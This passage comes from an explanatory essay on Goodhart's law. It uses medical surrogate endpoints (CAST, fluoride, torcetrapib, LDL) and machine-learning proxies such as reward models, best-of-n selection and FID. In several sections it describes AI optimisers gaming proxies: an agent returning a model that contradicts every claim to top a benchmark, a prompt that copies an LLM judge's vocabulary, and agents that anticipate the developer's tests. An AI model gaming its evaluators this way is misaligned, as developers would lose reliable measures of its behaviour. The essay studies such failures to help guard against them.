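Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Under Minimal Balance, every state that is truly best has at least one ignored feature above its minimum. If this holds, maximising the proxy never gives the best possible outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance is stronger, requiring that some ignored feature is above its minimum now and that every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world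 worse than it started.

The size of the loss also matters, because measuring the true value takes resources. In the happiness and beauty example, maximising happiness gives a total about 2.4 below the best attainable, a gap Neth calls the "ideal proxy loss". Finding and maximising the true value would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.4 units of value. The "actual proxy loss", measured from the starting point, is 1.75 for someone who starts with 3 of each and −0.25, a slight gain, for someone who starts with 2 of each.

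The developer's benchmark meets Actual Balance and does not take into account the percentage of true claims the model accepts. The untrained model accepts 95% of true claims and has a review score of 84, while a model that accepts none can have a review score of at most 20.

But the harm also depends on Actual Balance, the assumption that giving up some A always allows a higher P. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100, and a model that told true claims from false ones perfectly would have both P and A at 100. If the agent can reach such a model, it might return either that model or the one that contradicts everyone, since both get the same benchmark score. Actual Balance seems plausible for most proxies that leave out something important, but it has to be checked case by case.

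Neth's results also describe only where optimisation ends up, not how long the proxy remains useful on the way. That depends on the path the optimiser takes. In the two-ingredient model, the direct path to the highest P harms the target from the start, but another path might improve the target for a long time before harming it.

### When extrapolation is reasonable

A result from one family can carry over to others if the only way to raise the proxy is to do what also raises the target. Suppose a mathematician wants proofs of fifty stated conjectures and counts how many have a proof that an automatic checker accepts. If the checker has no bugs and the conjectures are stated correctly, the only way to raise the count is to prove more of them. This holds whether a student, a search program or an AI model produces the proofs. If the mathematician also wants proofs that people can learn from,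 the count is less reliable, because an unreadable proof adds as much to it as a clear one.

Closing the shortcuts to the proxy is not enough. It sets a to zero in the slope formula, but the remaining 1 + b is still negative if a separate route does more harm to the target than the shared cause does good. For example, even if a blood test accurately tracks a disease, a drug that improves the result can still harm patients through its effect on the liver. The developer therefore also needs either reason to think that the interventions have no large side effects on the target or a way to measure those side effects directly.

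Extrapolation is also reasonable if τ is known to be small, even when nobody understands the causal routes. Evidence that τ is small has to come from other families. If ten varied families have an average slope of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance that an eleventh has a negative slope is about half a per cent, even with τ at the upper end of its confidence interval, 0.37. This assumes that the eleventh resembles the first ten as much as they resemble one another. The developer has less reason to assume that when an optimiser picks a family for its unusually high proxy score.

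## Does a medical surrogate keep its meaning across kinds of treatment?

Medicine has some of the best evidence on how much the relation between proxy and target varies across families of interventions. For many important treatments, researchers eventually run a trial long enough to count deaths, fractures or heart attacks. They assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo, so a difference in deaths too large to be chance must come from the drug. Different drugs can also change the same laboratory value by different mechanisms, so researchers can compare patients' outcomes across mechanisms.

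Of the four surrogates described here, only LDL cholesterol had been thoroughly tested and validated with one class of drugs before researchers used it to judge another. The evidence for the other three was mostly a plausible mechanism and the observation that people with worse values tended to have worse outcomes.

### Irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s there was little evidence that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives, although it seemed reasonable. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, beta-blockers were the only drugs for irregular heartbeat that had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and their many other effects might have been responsible.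 No trial of the other drugs had found a significant benefit, though most of these trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats.

In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started a pilot study that compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. It tested whether the drugs could safely suppress the extra beats for a year and whether patients would keep taking them. More than 70 per cent of those who started the follow-up phase on encainide, flecainide or moricizine were still taking their drug at the end, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010). The institute dropped the fourth drug, imipramine. The pilot was too small to show any effect on deaths.

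The full trial, CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, adjusting the dose and checking the results with a portable heart monitor. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75 per cent. Only these patients entered the main comparison of an active drug with a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in every patient whose survival the trial compared.

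The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were meant to prevent, totalled 33 among patients on the drugs and 9 among those on placebo. The investigators stopped giving the two drugs in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives final counts of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, a difference of about 48 deaths per thousand patients.

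The trial continued with moricizine, and the investigators changed the protocol to enrol patients who were more likely to have serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped this part early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

CAST is a clear case of the surrogate paradox, but its surrogate was never validated. The original association between extra beats and sudden death could have arisen because a damaged heart causes both. That would explain why suppressing the beats did no good, but not why it did harm. The drugs must also have hurt patients in some other way, and the investigators could not say how.

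### Fluoride and bone density

Osteoporosis reduces bone density and makes bones break easily. Fluoride stimulates bone formation, so it seemed a promising treatment. *Fluoride therapy for osteoporosis* (1991), a review of studies with doses of 15 to 43 milligrams of fluoride a day, found that spinal bone density rose steadily over time, and faster at higher doses. The correlation between dose and rate of increase was only 0.34, so dose accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in rate.

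This dose-response result covered only the proxy. Almost no well-controlled study had counted fractures, and in the early 1980s the US National Institutes of Health asked researchers to propose trials that would. *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, by Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues, reports further results from one such trial. For four years, 202 women with osteoporosis took calcium and either a placebo or 75 milligrams of sodium fluoride a day. That dose contains about 34 milligrams of fluoride, well within the range in the review.

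Bone density in the fluoride group rose by 35 per cent in the lower spine and 12 per cent at the neck of the thigh bone, compared with the placebo group. But the women taking fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

Fluoride had changed the kind of bone the women had as well as the amount. Density rose most in the spine, where much of the bone is spongy, but fell by 4 per cent in the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard outer bone. The new bone may also have been weaker than normal bone of the same density. A scan of the spine would not have shown the loss in the forearm or any weakness in the new bone.

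In this case, a dose-response study that counted fractures might have revealed the harm without testing any other treatment. Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000) reviewed the trials in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* and concluded that higher doses increased the risk of fractures outside the spine and did not affect the rate of vertebral fractures.

### HDL cholesterol and torcetrapib

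HDL cholesterol is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises it by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles in the blood. This approach had some biological support. *Structure-based mechanism and inhibition of cholesteryl ester transfer protein* notes that people who lack CETP have high HDL, and that blocking the protein reduced artery disease in rabbits. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes an early study in healthy volunteers in which HDL rose with the dose, by up to 90 per cent, and LDL (the "bad" cholesterol) fell by up to 42 per cent. But in *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis*, Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007) described the functional effects of raising HDL this way as uncertain.

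The large outcome trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All took the statin atorvastatin, and about half also took torcetrapib. The trial ended early, in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72 per cent and their LDL had fallen by 25 per cent. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25 per cent higher than with atorvastatin alone, and the death rate was 58 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 14 to 119 per cent).

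Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the level of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The effect on blood pressure seems to be independent of CETP, because it also occurs in rats, which don't have the protein. This effect was known before the trial ended. MDedge, a medical news service, quoted a Dr Davidson who had expected the large rise in HDL to outweigh any harm from higher blood pressure.

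Researchers disagree about whether such side effects explain the result. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that they would have had to be implausibly large. On its figures, the fall in LDL should have reduced deaths by 25 per cent and the rise in HDL by 75 per cent, so side effects would have had to cancel both reductions and then increase deaths by another 25 per cent. This calculation assumes that raising HDL saves lives, and it seems a better argument against that assumption than against side effects. If raising HDL in this way does little, much smaller side effects could explain the deaths.

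Dalcetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, supports this reading. It raised HDL by 31 to 40 per cent without raising blood pressure, but did not reduce cardiovascular events.

Even drugs that block the same protein may have different effects on patients. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* compares four CETP inhibitors and finds substantial differences in their effects on cholesterol, blood pressure, cardiovascular events and deaths. One of them, anacetrapib, reduced events in a trial with a median follow-up of about four years. The trial of another, evacetrapib, stopped for lack of benefit after a little over two years, sooner than anacetrapib's benefit had appeared. The difference between these two results may therefore be partly due to the length of the trials.

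### LDL cholesterol

LDL cholesterol has a much better record. Statins lower it by blocking cholesterol production in the liver. The liver responds by making more LDL receptors, the proteins that remove LDL from the blood. In pooled statin trials, each reduction of 1 mmol/L in LDL was associated with 22 per cent fewer cases of coronary disease and stroke and 10 per cent fewer deaths, according to *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction*. The benefit did not depend on patients' starting LDL.

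This was strong evidence, but it all came from one class of drugs. Statins might have prevented heart attacks mainly in some other way, such as by reducing inflammation, and the fall in LDL might only have shown how strongly the drug was acting. Trials of drugs with other mechanisms could test this.

Ezetimibe reduces the amount of cholesterol that the gut absorbs. *Reasons Why Combination Therapy Should Be the New Standard of Care* reports that in the IMPROVE-IT trial, ezetimibe reduced cardiovascular events in proportion to the fall in LDL, in line with the statin trials. PCSK9 inhibitors block a protein that destroys LDL receptors. The FOURIER trial tested one of them, evolocumab, in patients already on other cholesterol-lowering treatment. The drug reduced the main combined measure of cardiovascular events by 15 per cent after 2.2 years.

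Silverman, Ference and colleagues (2016), in *Association between lowering LDL-C and cardiovascular risk reduction among different therapeutic interventions*, pooled 49 trials with 312,175 participants to compare the size of the benefit across treatments. According to 2 Minute Medicine, each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL lowered the risk of major vascular events by 23 per cent with statins and by 25 per cent with other established treatments that work mainly through the LDL receptor. The confidence interval for the second group runs from 14 to 34 per cent, so the true effects could differ by more than the estimates do, but this similarity is close to what a developer would hope to see across families of interventions.

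Statins, ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors act on different targets, but all of them increase the number of LDL receptors, so the treatments are less varied than they look. Silverman and colleagues took this into account, suggesting in a passage quoted by Healio (2016) that other interventions might bring the same benefit, "especially those that ultimately act predominantly through upregulation of LDL receptor expression". *Working towards full eradication of lipid-driven cardiovascular risk* reports that some older LDL-lowering drugs, including niacin and fibrates, did not consistently reduce cardiovascular risk.

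The relation can also vary with the patients. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention* analyses 17 trials of statins and other drugs. On average, lowering LDL-C by 1 mmol/L cut the rate of cardiovascular events by 28 per cent. The estimated cut was 36 per cent in populations where 1 per cent of untreated people had an event each year, and 13 per cent where 3 per cent did. In absolute terms, these cuts are almost the same, at 3.6 and 3.9 fewer events a year per thousand people. The choice between relative and absolute measures of the outcome can therefore affect whether a surrogate seems to keep its meaning.

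Torcetrapib is a problem for LDL as a surrogate too. It lowered LDL by a quarter, which is a fall of 0.5 mmol/L for a patient who starts at 2 mmol/L. The pooled statin results predict about 12 per cent fewer cardiovascular events from a fall of that size, but ILLUMINATE found 25 per cent more. Torcetrapib probably did harm by another route, so this result doesn't refute the evidence that lowering LDL helps. But even dozens of trials of other drugs, which give good evidence about the benefit a new drug brings by lowering LDL, give almost none about its separate effect on the patient, which is b in the slope formula (1 + b)/(1 + a).

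### Regulators and health-technology bodies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists surrogates that drug companies may be able to use, and includes a column for the drug's mechanism of action. The FDA decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate, depending partly on the disease, the patients, the mechanism and the other treatments available. If it approves a drug early based on a surrogate and later trials fail to show the expected benefit, it stops accepting the surrogate for that use.

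Under the entry for bone density, a company can use density to show that a drug works in men, or in patients whose osteoporosis comes from steroid treatment, but only after showing that the drug reduces new vertebral fractures in postmenopausal women. Density can thus extend the evidence for one drug to new groups of patients, but each new drug must first pass a fracture trial, which fluoride failed to do.

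Other entries are broader. The table lists blood pressure as "mechanism agnostic" because many mechanisms are associated with it. For LDL in people with high cholesterol, the mechanism column lists only "lipid-lowering", which describes a drug's effect on the surrogate, not how the drug achieves it. Torcetrapib arguably would have fit that description, although the case-by-case rule would have let the FDA demand more.

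Regulators judge whether a drug is safe and effective. Health-technology bodies, which advise health services on what to pay for, also have to estimate its long-term benefits and costs, as *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* explains. *Quo Vadis HTA for Medical Devices in Central and Eastern Europe* (Daubner-Bendes, Kovács and colleagues, 2021) recommends that assessors use a surrogate only for "the same intervention, class of technology and comparator as the validation". But it also advises them to accept, in their main analysis, any surrogate that a major regulator or health-technology body has endorsed, and to test how much the conclusions depend on that surrogate. The two recommendations could conflict if the endorsement was based on trials of another class of treatment.

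*Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, the report of an expert task force convened in 2024, distinguishes three levels of evidence: biological plausibility, a link between surrogate and outcome in patients, and a relation between treatments' effects on the surrogate and their effects on the outcome. Researchers can estimate the last of these by comparing many trials. The table uses these levels to classify what was known before each outcome trial.

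| Surrogate and treatment | Plausible mechanism | Link in patients | Earlier trials that measured effects on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra heartbeats, CAST drugs | Yes | Yes | Benefit from beta-blockers only |
| Bone density, fluoride | Yes | Yes | Almost none that were well controlled |
| HDL cholesterol, torcetrapib | Yes | Yes | None of CETP inhibitors |
| LDL cholesterol, PCSK9 inhibitors | Yes | Yes | Many of statins, and one of ezetimibe |

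### The cost of waiting for outcomes

If regulators demanded an outcome trial for every new class of treatment, patients would wait longer for the ones that work. Suppose a new drug would lower LDL by 1 mmol/L in a million people, 3 per cent of whom have a cardiovascular event each year. If it prevented 3.9 events per thousand people, each year of delay would mean about 3,900 more events. CAST's excess of 48 deaths per thousand in ten months would come to about 58,000 deaths a year in a million people. If an event counted as much as a death, even a 7 per cent chance of harm on that scale would justify a year's delay. The comparison is rough because the CAST patients were at unusually high risk, but it shows why regulators might reasonably ask for different evidence about different drugs.

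An outcome trial may be impractical for some diseases. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) discusses inherited diseases, most of which affect fewer than one person in 10,000. Few patients are available, researchers may not know how the disease would progress without treatment, and studies may be too short to measure survival. Doctors often give a gene therapy only once, so they can't adjust the dose as they would with a pill. Requiring survival data could in practice leave patients with no treatment.

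Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease if its effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but further trials must then confirm the benefit. Ayupova and colleagues give the example of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved this way in 2023 because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The FDA granted full approval when the confirmatory data arrived. Accelerated approval gets a drug to patients sooner, but those who take it before the benefit is confirmed bear the risk that the surrogate is misleading.

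### Drug development and optimisation

Drug development is a weak form of optimisation. The CAST pilot compared four drugs, and only four CETP inhibitors had completed outcome trials when *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reviewed them. Developers also choose drugs partly for their safety and what biologists know about their mechanisms, rather than giving patients thousands of substances and keeping whichever raises HDL most. CAST came closest to a search on the surrogate, because doctors tried drugs on each patient until one suppressed the extra beats, but they had only three drugs to choose from.

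Ordinary differences between treatments were therefore enough to make these surrogates fail, without much selection for extreme values. A large search could make them fail more badly, but the drug trials don't measure how much more.

These cases also don't show how often surrogates fail. CAST and torcetrapib are famous because their results were so bad, and a fair estimate would have to include all the surrogates that caused no trouble. Even a good estimate of τ for drugs would not show how much the slope varies between ways of training an AI model.

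## How does an optimiser leave the interventions on which the proxy was tested?

A drug company could improve its results on a surrogate by raising the dose, by switching to a drug with a different mechanism, or by running twenty small trials and reporting only the best. An optimiser can raise a proxy in equivalent ways, often all at once, and evidence that protects against one may offer little protection against the others.

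### Dose, kind and luck

The simplest way for an optimiser to leave the tested interventions is to use a larger dose in the same family. A relationship that looks linear over a short range may curve beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the terms a simple formula omits can be small in the observed range and matter much more outside it. If the proxy equals the dose t and the target equals t − t²/100, the two differ by at most 5 per cent for doses up to 5. At a dose of 50 the target is half the proxy, and at 100 it is zero. The remedy is to measure the target at the larger dose or to stay within the tested range.

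An optimiser can also make a different kind of change from those tested. The hypothetical agent did this when it found a model that contradicts every claim, and drug companies did it when they moved from statins to CETP inhibitors. Testing the old kind of change at more doses doesn't help. Someone has to measure the target under the new kind of change or prevent the optimiser from making it.

Finally, an optimiser can stay in the tested family, at a tested dose, and select for favourable measurement errors. Suppose the developer trains forty models with 20 per cent corrective examples, differing only in their random starting numbers, and each really corrects 70 per cent of false claims. If the benchmark has 100 conversations, chance moves each score by about 4.6 points either way. The best of the forty will score about 80, the same as the model trained on 40 per cent corrective examples,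 although it is no better than the other thirty-nine. If the developer scored it again on fresh conversations, its score would fall back to about 70. Rescoring would not expose the model that contradicts everyone, which would score 100 again.

### How a search finds new kinds of change

Gradient training calculates how the proxy would respond to a small change in each of the model's internal numbers and changes each number in proportion to that response. It moves in the tested direction only if that is the fastest way to raise the proxy, so it can leave the tested family even when it starts from a tested intervention. In the two-ingredient model, an answer with 1 unit of substance and 0.1 of appearance has a proxy value of 1.2 and a target value of 0.9. A gradient step of length 0.5 from that point adds twice as much appearance as substance, so the proxy rises by 1.12 and the target falls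 by 0.22. If the proxy gave equal weight to a thousand features and the tested family changed only one, the gradient would point 88 degrees away from the tested direction.

An agent that edits prompts, data or code isn't restricted to small steps. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word instructions. Most are nonsense, but nobody could list the sensible ones in advance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompts, and gives an example from a production system. After a prompt revision, a language-model judge passed 80.0 per cent of the system's explanations, up from 23.1 per cent. The revised prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects hadn't changed.

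Repeated feedback helps a search to find such quirks, even if each piece is a single number. Suppose an agent that knows nothing takes a true-or-false test with 100 questions. It submits 100 random answer sheets, sees only their total scores, and reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below 50. The sheets now average about 54. If the agent then answers each question by majority vote among the sheets, the small advantages add up and it can expect to score about 79, though on a new test it could expect only 50.

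New questions would expose this agent, but not the prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary if the same judge marked the answers. Wahi notes that a second judge may catch what the first misses, although two judges can share a weakness, such as a preference for long answers.

### The effect of a fixed budget

An optimiser can also harm the target by taking resources away from whatever the proxy omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that maximising such a proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, and Neth builds on this theorem.

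Their example is a system that recommends content. The target is the sum of four things its designers care about: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The model represents limited attention and screen space by requiring the squares of the four to add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

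Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of the four can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early trades benefit the designers because raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget (2² − 1²), while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. Once all four attributes reach 5, the designers lose more than they gain from each further increase in the proxy. A dose-response test that stopped at 5 would have shown proxy and target rising together.

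Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value it adds per unit of budget. They prove that optimising a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes improves the target at first, provided the optimiser wastes nothing. Without that condition, even the first step could make the target worse, because an optimiser could destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The guarantee also holds only while those attributes remain the most sensitive, so the designers would have to revise the proxy as the system changed.

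### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, a model produces n answers to the same question, a scorer rates them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. It is the easiest optimiser to analyse because it does not change the model.

Suppose the proxy is P = V + E, where the target V and the error E are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. P then has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so if the sample with the highest proxy value is selected from 16, its expected proxy value is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. V and E have equal variance, so each supplies half of this on average, and the expected target value is 1.25. With 1,000 samples, the expected proxy value is 4.58 and the expected target value is 2.29.

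Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. For independent normal variables, the expected target of an option with proxy value p is

E[V | P = p] = E[V] + (p − E[P]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

Under this formula, the target always rises with the proxy, but more slowly. The winner is therefore worse than a user would expect from its score, but still better than a random answer. Selecting directly on the target would have given 1.77 with 16 samples and 3.24 with 1,000, so the error loses about 29 per cent of the possible gain.

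The formula also provides a remedy, which is to multiply each score's distance from the average by the fraction at the end. *Embedded Agency* (2019) regards this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since ordinary Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. The correction changes the forecast, but it can change the winner only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with an error variance of 3 implies an expected target of 0.75, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 implies 1.

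### Heavy-tailed errors

This reassuring result depends on how the errors are distributed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. When the sum of two variables is very large, both are usually fairly large if they are normal, but if one is heavy-tailed, it usually accounts for almost all of the sum.

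*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of selecting for high proxy scores depends on how heavy the tails of the proxy's errors are. If the errors are independent of the target and have sufficiently heavier tails, the target's expected value returns to its average before selection as the required score rises without limit. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, as normal errors are, and the target has no upper limit, its expected value keeps rising.

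A crude example shows how the gain disappears. Suppose a scorer is exactly right about 999 outputs in 1,000. In the remaining one, a bug adds an error so large and variable that the output with the biggest error always gets the highest score. The errors are unrelated to quality, so when a output with the bug scores highest, its average target is 0. With 1,000 samples, there is a 37 per cent chance that none has the bug, and the top-scoring output then has an expected target of 3.24. The overall expected target is therefore 0.37 × 3.24, or about 1.19.

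| Samples | Expected target, normal errors | Expected target, rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The scorer with the bug is the better one for small searches but useless for large ones. A developer who checked it on 100 random outputs would find no error nine times out of ten. In a related result, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the correlation between proxy and target is negative among the options with the highest proxy values.

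Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and used as the proxy when developers train another model. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts and ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring ones. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. The search could cover only a minute part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so the reward models could still make enormous errors on some of the rest.

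Light tails aren't enough if the size of the error depends on the quality of the output. In another of the paper's examples, the target is normal with variance 1, and the scorer is exact except on mediocre outputs, those with a target between −1 and 1, where its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. Under strong selection, mediocre outputs with large positive errors take almost all the top places. The paper gives the limit of the expected target as 0. With normal tails, the limit is actually 1, the top of the mediocre range, but further selection still brings no improvement.

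### Distance from the starting model

Since a proxy is usually most reliable near the model on which people tested it, developers often measure how far an optimised model has moved. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) log [new(y) / old(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y, new(y) and old(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to y, and log is the natural logarithm. If the old model gives two replies equally often and the new one always gives the first, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

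For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the old model's outputs that a given output beats on the proxy. Selection makes this output nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, because any of the n samples could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.84 for 16 samples and 5.91 for 1,000. Many papers treat the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that it is only an upper bound. It is accurate when every single output is very improbable, as with long replies. With two equally likely replies, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large n is.

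The divergence measures how much the outputs have changed, but it doesn't show whether the proxy still scores them correctly. Suppose the old model gives one reply once in a million times, and a bug gives that reply a score of 10,000 while other replies average about 0. A new model that gives this reply once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score of about 10. Its divergence from the old model is only about 0.006, a thousandth of the figure for best-of-1,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the old model's scores are heavy-tailed, a new model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. In practice, they found no way to raise the score so much with so little divergence. Using the highest-scoring text from their search 1 per cent of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by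 less than 0.03.

Even without enormous errors, a proxy may overrate one model less than another that has stayed closer to the starting model. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely replies, all worthless, where the proxy gives 1 to the second and 0 to the others. On average, it overrates the starting model by a third of a point. Raising the probability of the first reply to 70 per cent and lowering the others to 15 per cent each produces a divergence from the starting model of 0.280, and the overrating falls to 0.15. If the second reply is instead raised to 40 per cent at the expense of the third, the divergence is only 0.013, but the overrating rises to 0.40.

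A small divergence offers some protection when errors are limited in size. If they all lie within a range of width M, the average overrating can change by at most M√(D/2), where D is the divergence. For M = 1, this limit is 0.05 at a divergence of 0.005. At 1.84, the divergence for best-of-16, the limit is 0.96, which rules out almost nothing.

Wahi compares mathematical stand-ins for training, selection and prompting on a model with five possible outputs and an average true value of 0.31. The stand-in for training can move probability freely between outputs, while the one for prompting can shift it only along one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. The comparison uses two scorers. The first overrates two rare outputs, with true values of 0.4 and 0.1, and the second overrates the most common output, which is worthless.

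| Method | True value when the scorer overrates rare outputs | True value when it overrates the most common output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls |
| Selection | Rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 | Falls |
| Prompting | Ends at 0.60 | Ends at 0.04 |

The restricted method can't concentrate on the rare outputs, which protects it from the first scorer's mistakes but not from the second's. These results are exact calculations on invented numbers, not experiments with language models, but they show that no single ranking of the three methods by safety holds in every case.

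Gao and colleagues also advise against using the divergence to compare different optimisers. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the target, while a small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour substantially. Capping the number of words an agent may change in a prompt limits behaviour even less directly, because one added line telling the model to dispute whatever the user says could affect every reply.

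### The four types of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by their cause, and their four types correspond only roughly to changes of dose, kind and luck.

| Type | What goes wrong | Usual route | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores include favourable error | Luck | Fresh measurements, or adjusting the score |
| Extremal | The old relationship fails at extreme values | A larger dose, or selection of rare outputs | Measuring the target at the extremes |
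| Causal | The intervention breaks or bypasses the link between proxy and target | A different kind of change | Measuring the target under that kind of change |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the proxy | Any of these | Tests the agent can't anticipate |

*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. One can estimate ordinary error from the available data, but not what happens outside their range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, and no number of readings on calm days will reveal this. When errors are heavy-tailed, selection can cause an extremal failure without anyone intervening in the system.

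Causal effects require an intervention. A school that selects the students with the highest grades may overestimate those students a little, but it doesn't change the link between grades and learning. A teacher who raises the grades directly breaks that link. Well-meant actions can also break the link between a proxy and its goal. For example, someone who builds windmills where the wind is strongest may build so many that they slow the wind.

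Manheim and Garrabrant call one of the adversarial effects the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In their model, a regulator rewards an agent for raising a metric, and the agent then finds and changes another cause of the metric, one that had been constant or unobserved. The developer's benchmark fits this pattern closely, because the model's acceptance of true claims stayed at 95 per cent throughout the tests and the agent was free to change that rate.

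Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments, because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the trends they measured might not hold once models could. For the other three types, the developer can test more interventions and rely on the results while the search runs. But an agent that knows which tests the developer will use can look for changes that pass them.

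## What happens when tested image metrics and reward models become objectives?

Machine-learning researchers can optimise a proxy much harder than drug developers can. They can run an optimiser on a metric that has passed its tests and look at the results. Image generation is a good place to start because its best-known metric was introduced with tests on images that had increasing amounts of several kinds of damage.

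### The validation of FID

An image generator trained on photographs of faces should produce new pictures that could pass for photographs from the same set. The new pictures have no originals to be compared with individually, so researchers compare the whole set of generated pictures with the set of real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for this purpose.

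FID relies on Inception-v3, a neural network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Just before it assigns a class, the network reduces each image to 2,048 numbers, known as features. Let m and C be the means and covariances of these features in the generated images, and m_r and C_r the same quantities in the real ones. Then

FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^½),

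where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, this would reduce to (m − m_r)² + (s − s_r)², where s and s_r are the two standard deviations. An FID of zero means that the two sets have the same means and covariances, so lower is better.

To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in six ways. They added random noise, blur, black rectangles, a swirl, or black and white specks, or they replaced some of the faces with ImageNet pictures of other things. Each kind of damage had four levels, including zero, so they replaced 0, 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the faces, for example. FID rose at every step for all six kinds, while an older metric, the Inception Score, fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. *TREND* (2021) later used the same kind of test for another image metric, with noise, blur and random erasing.

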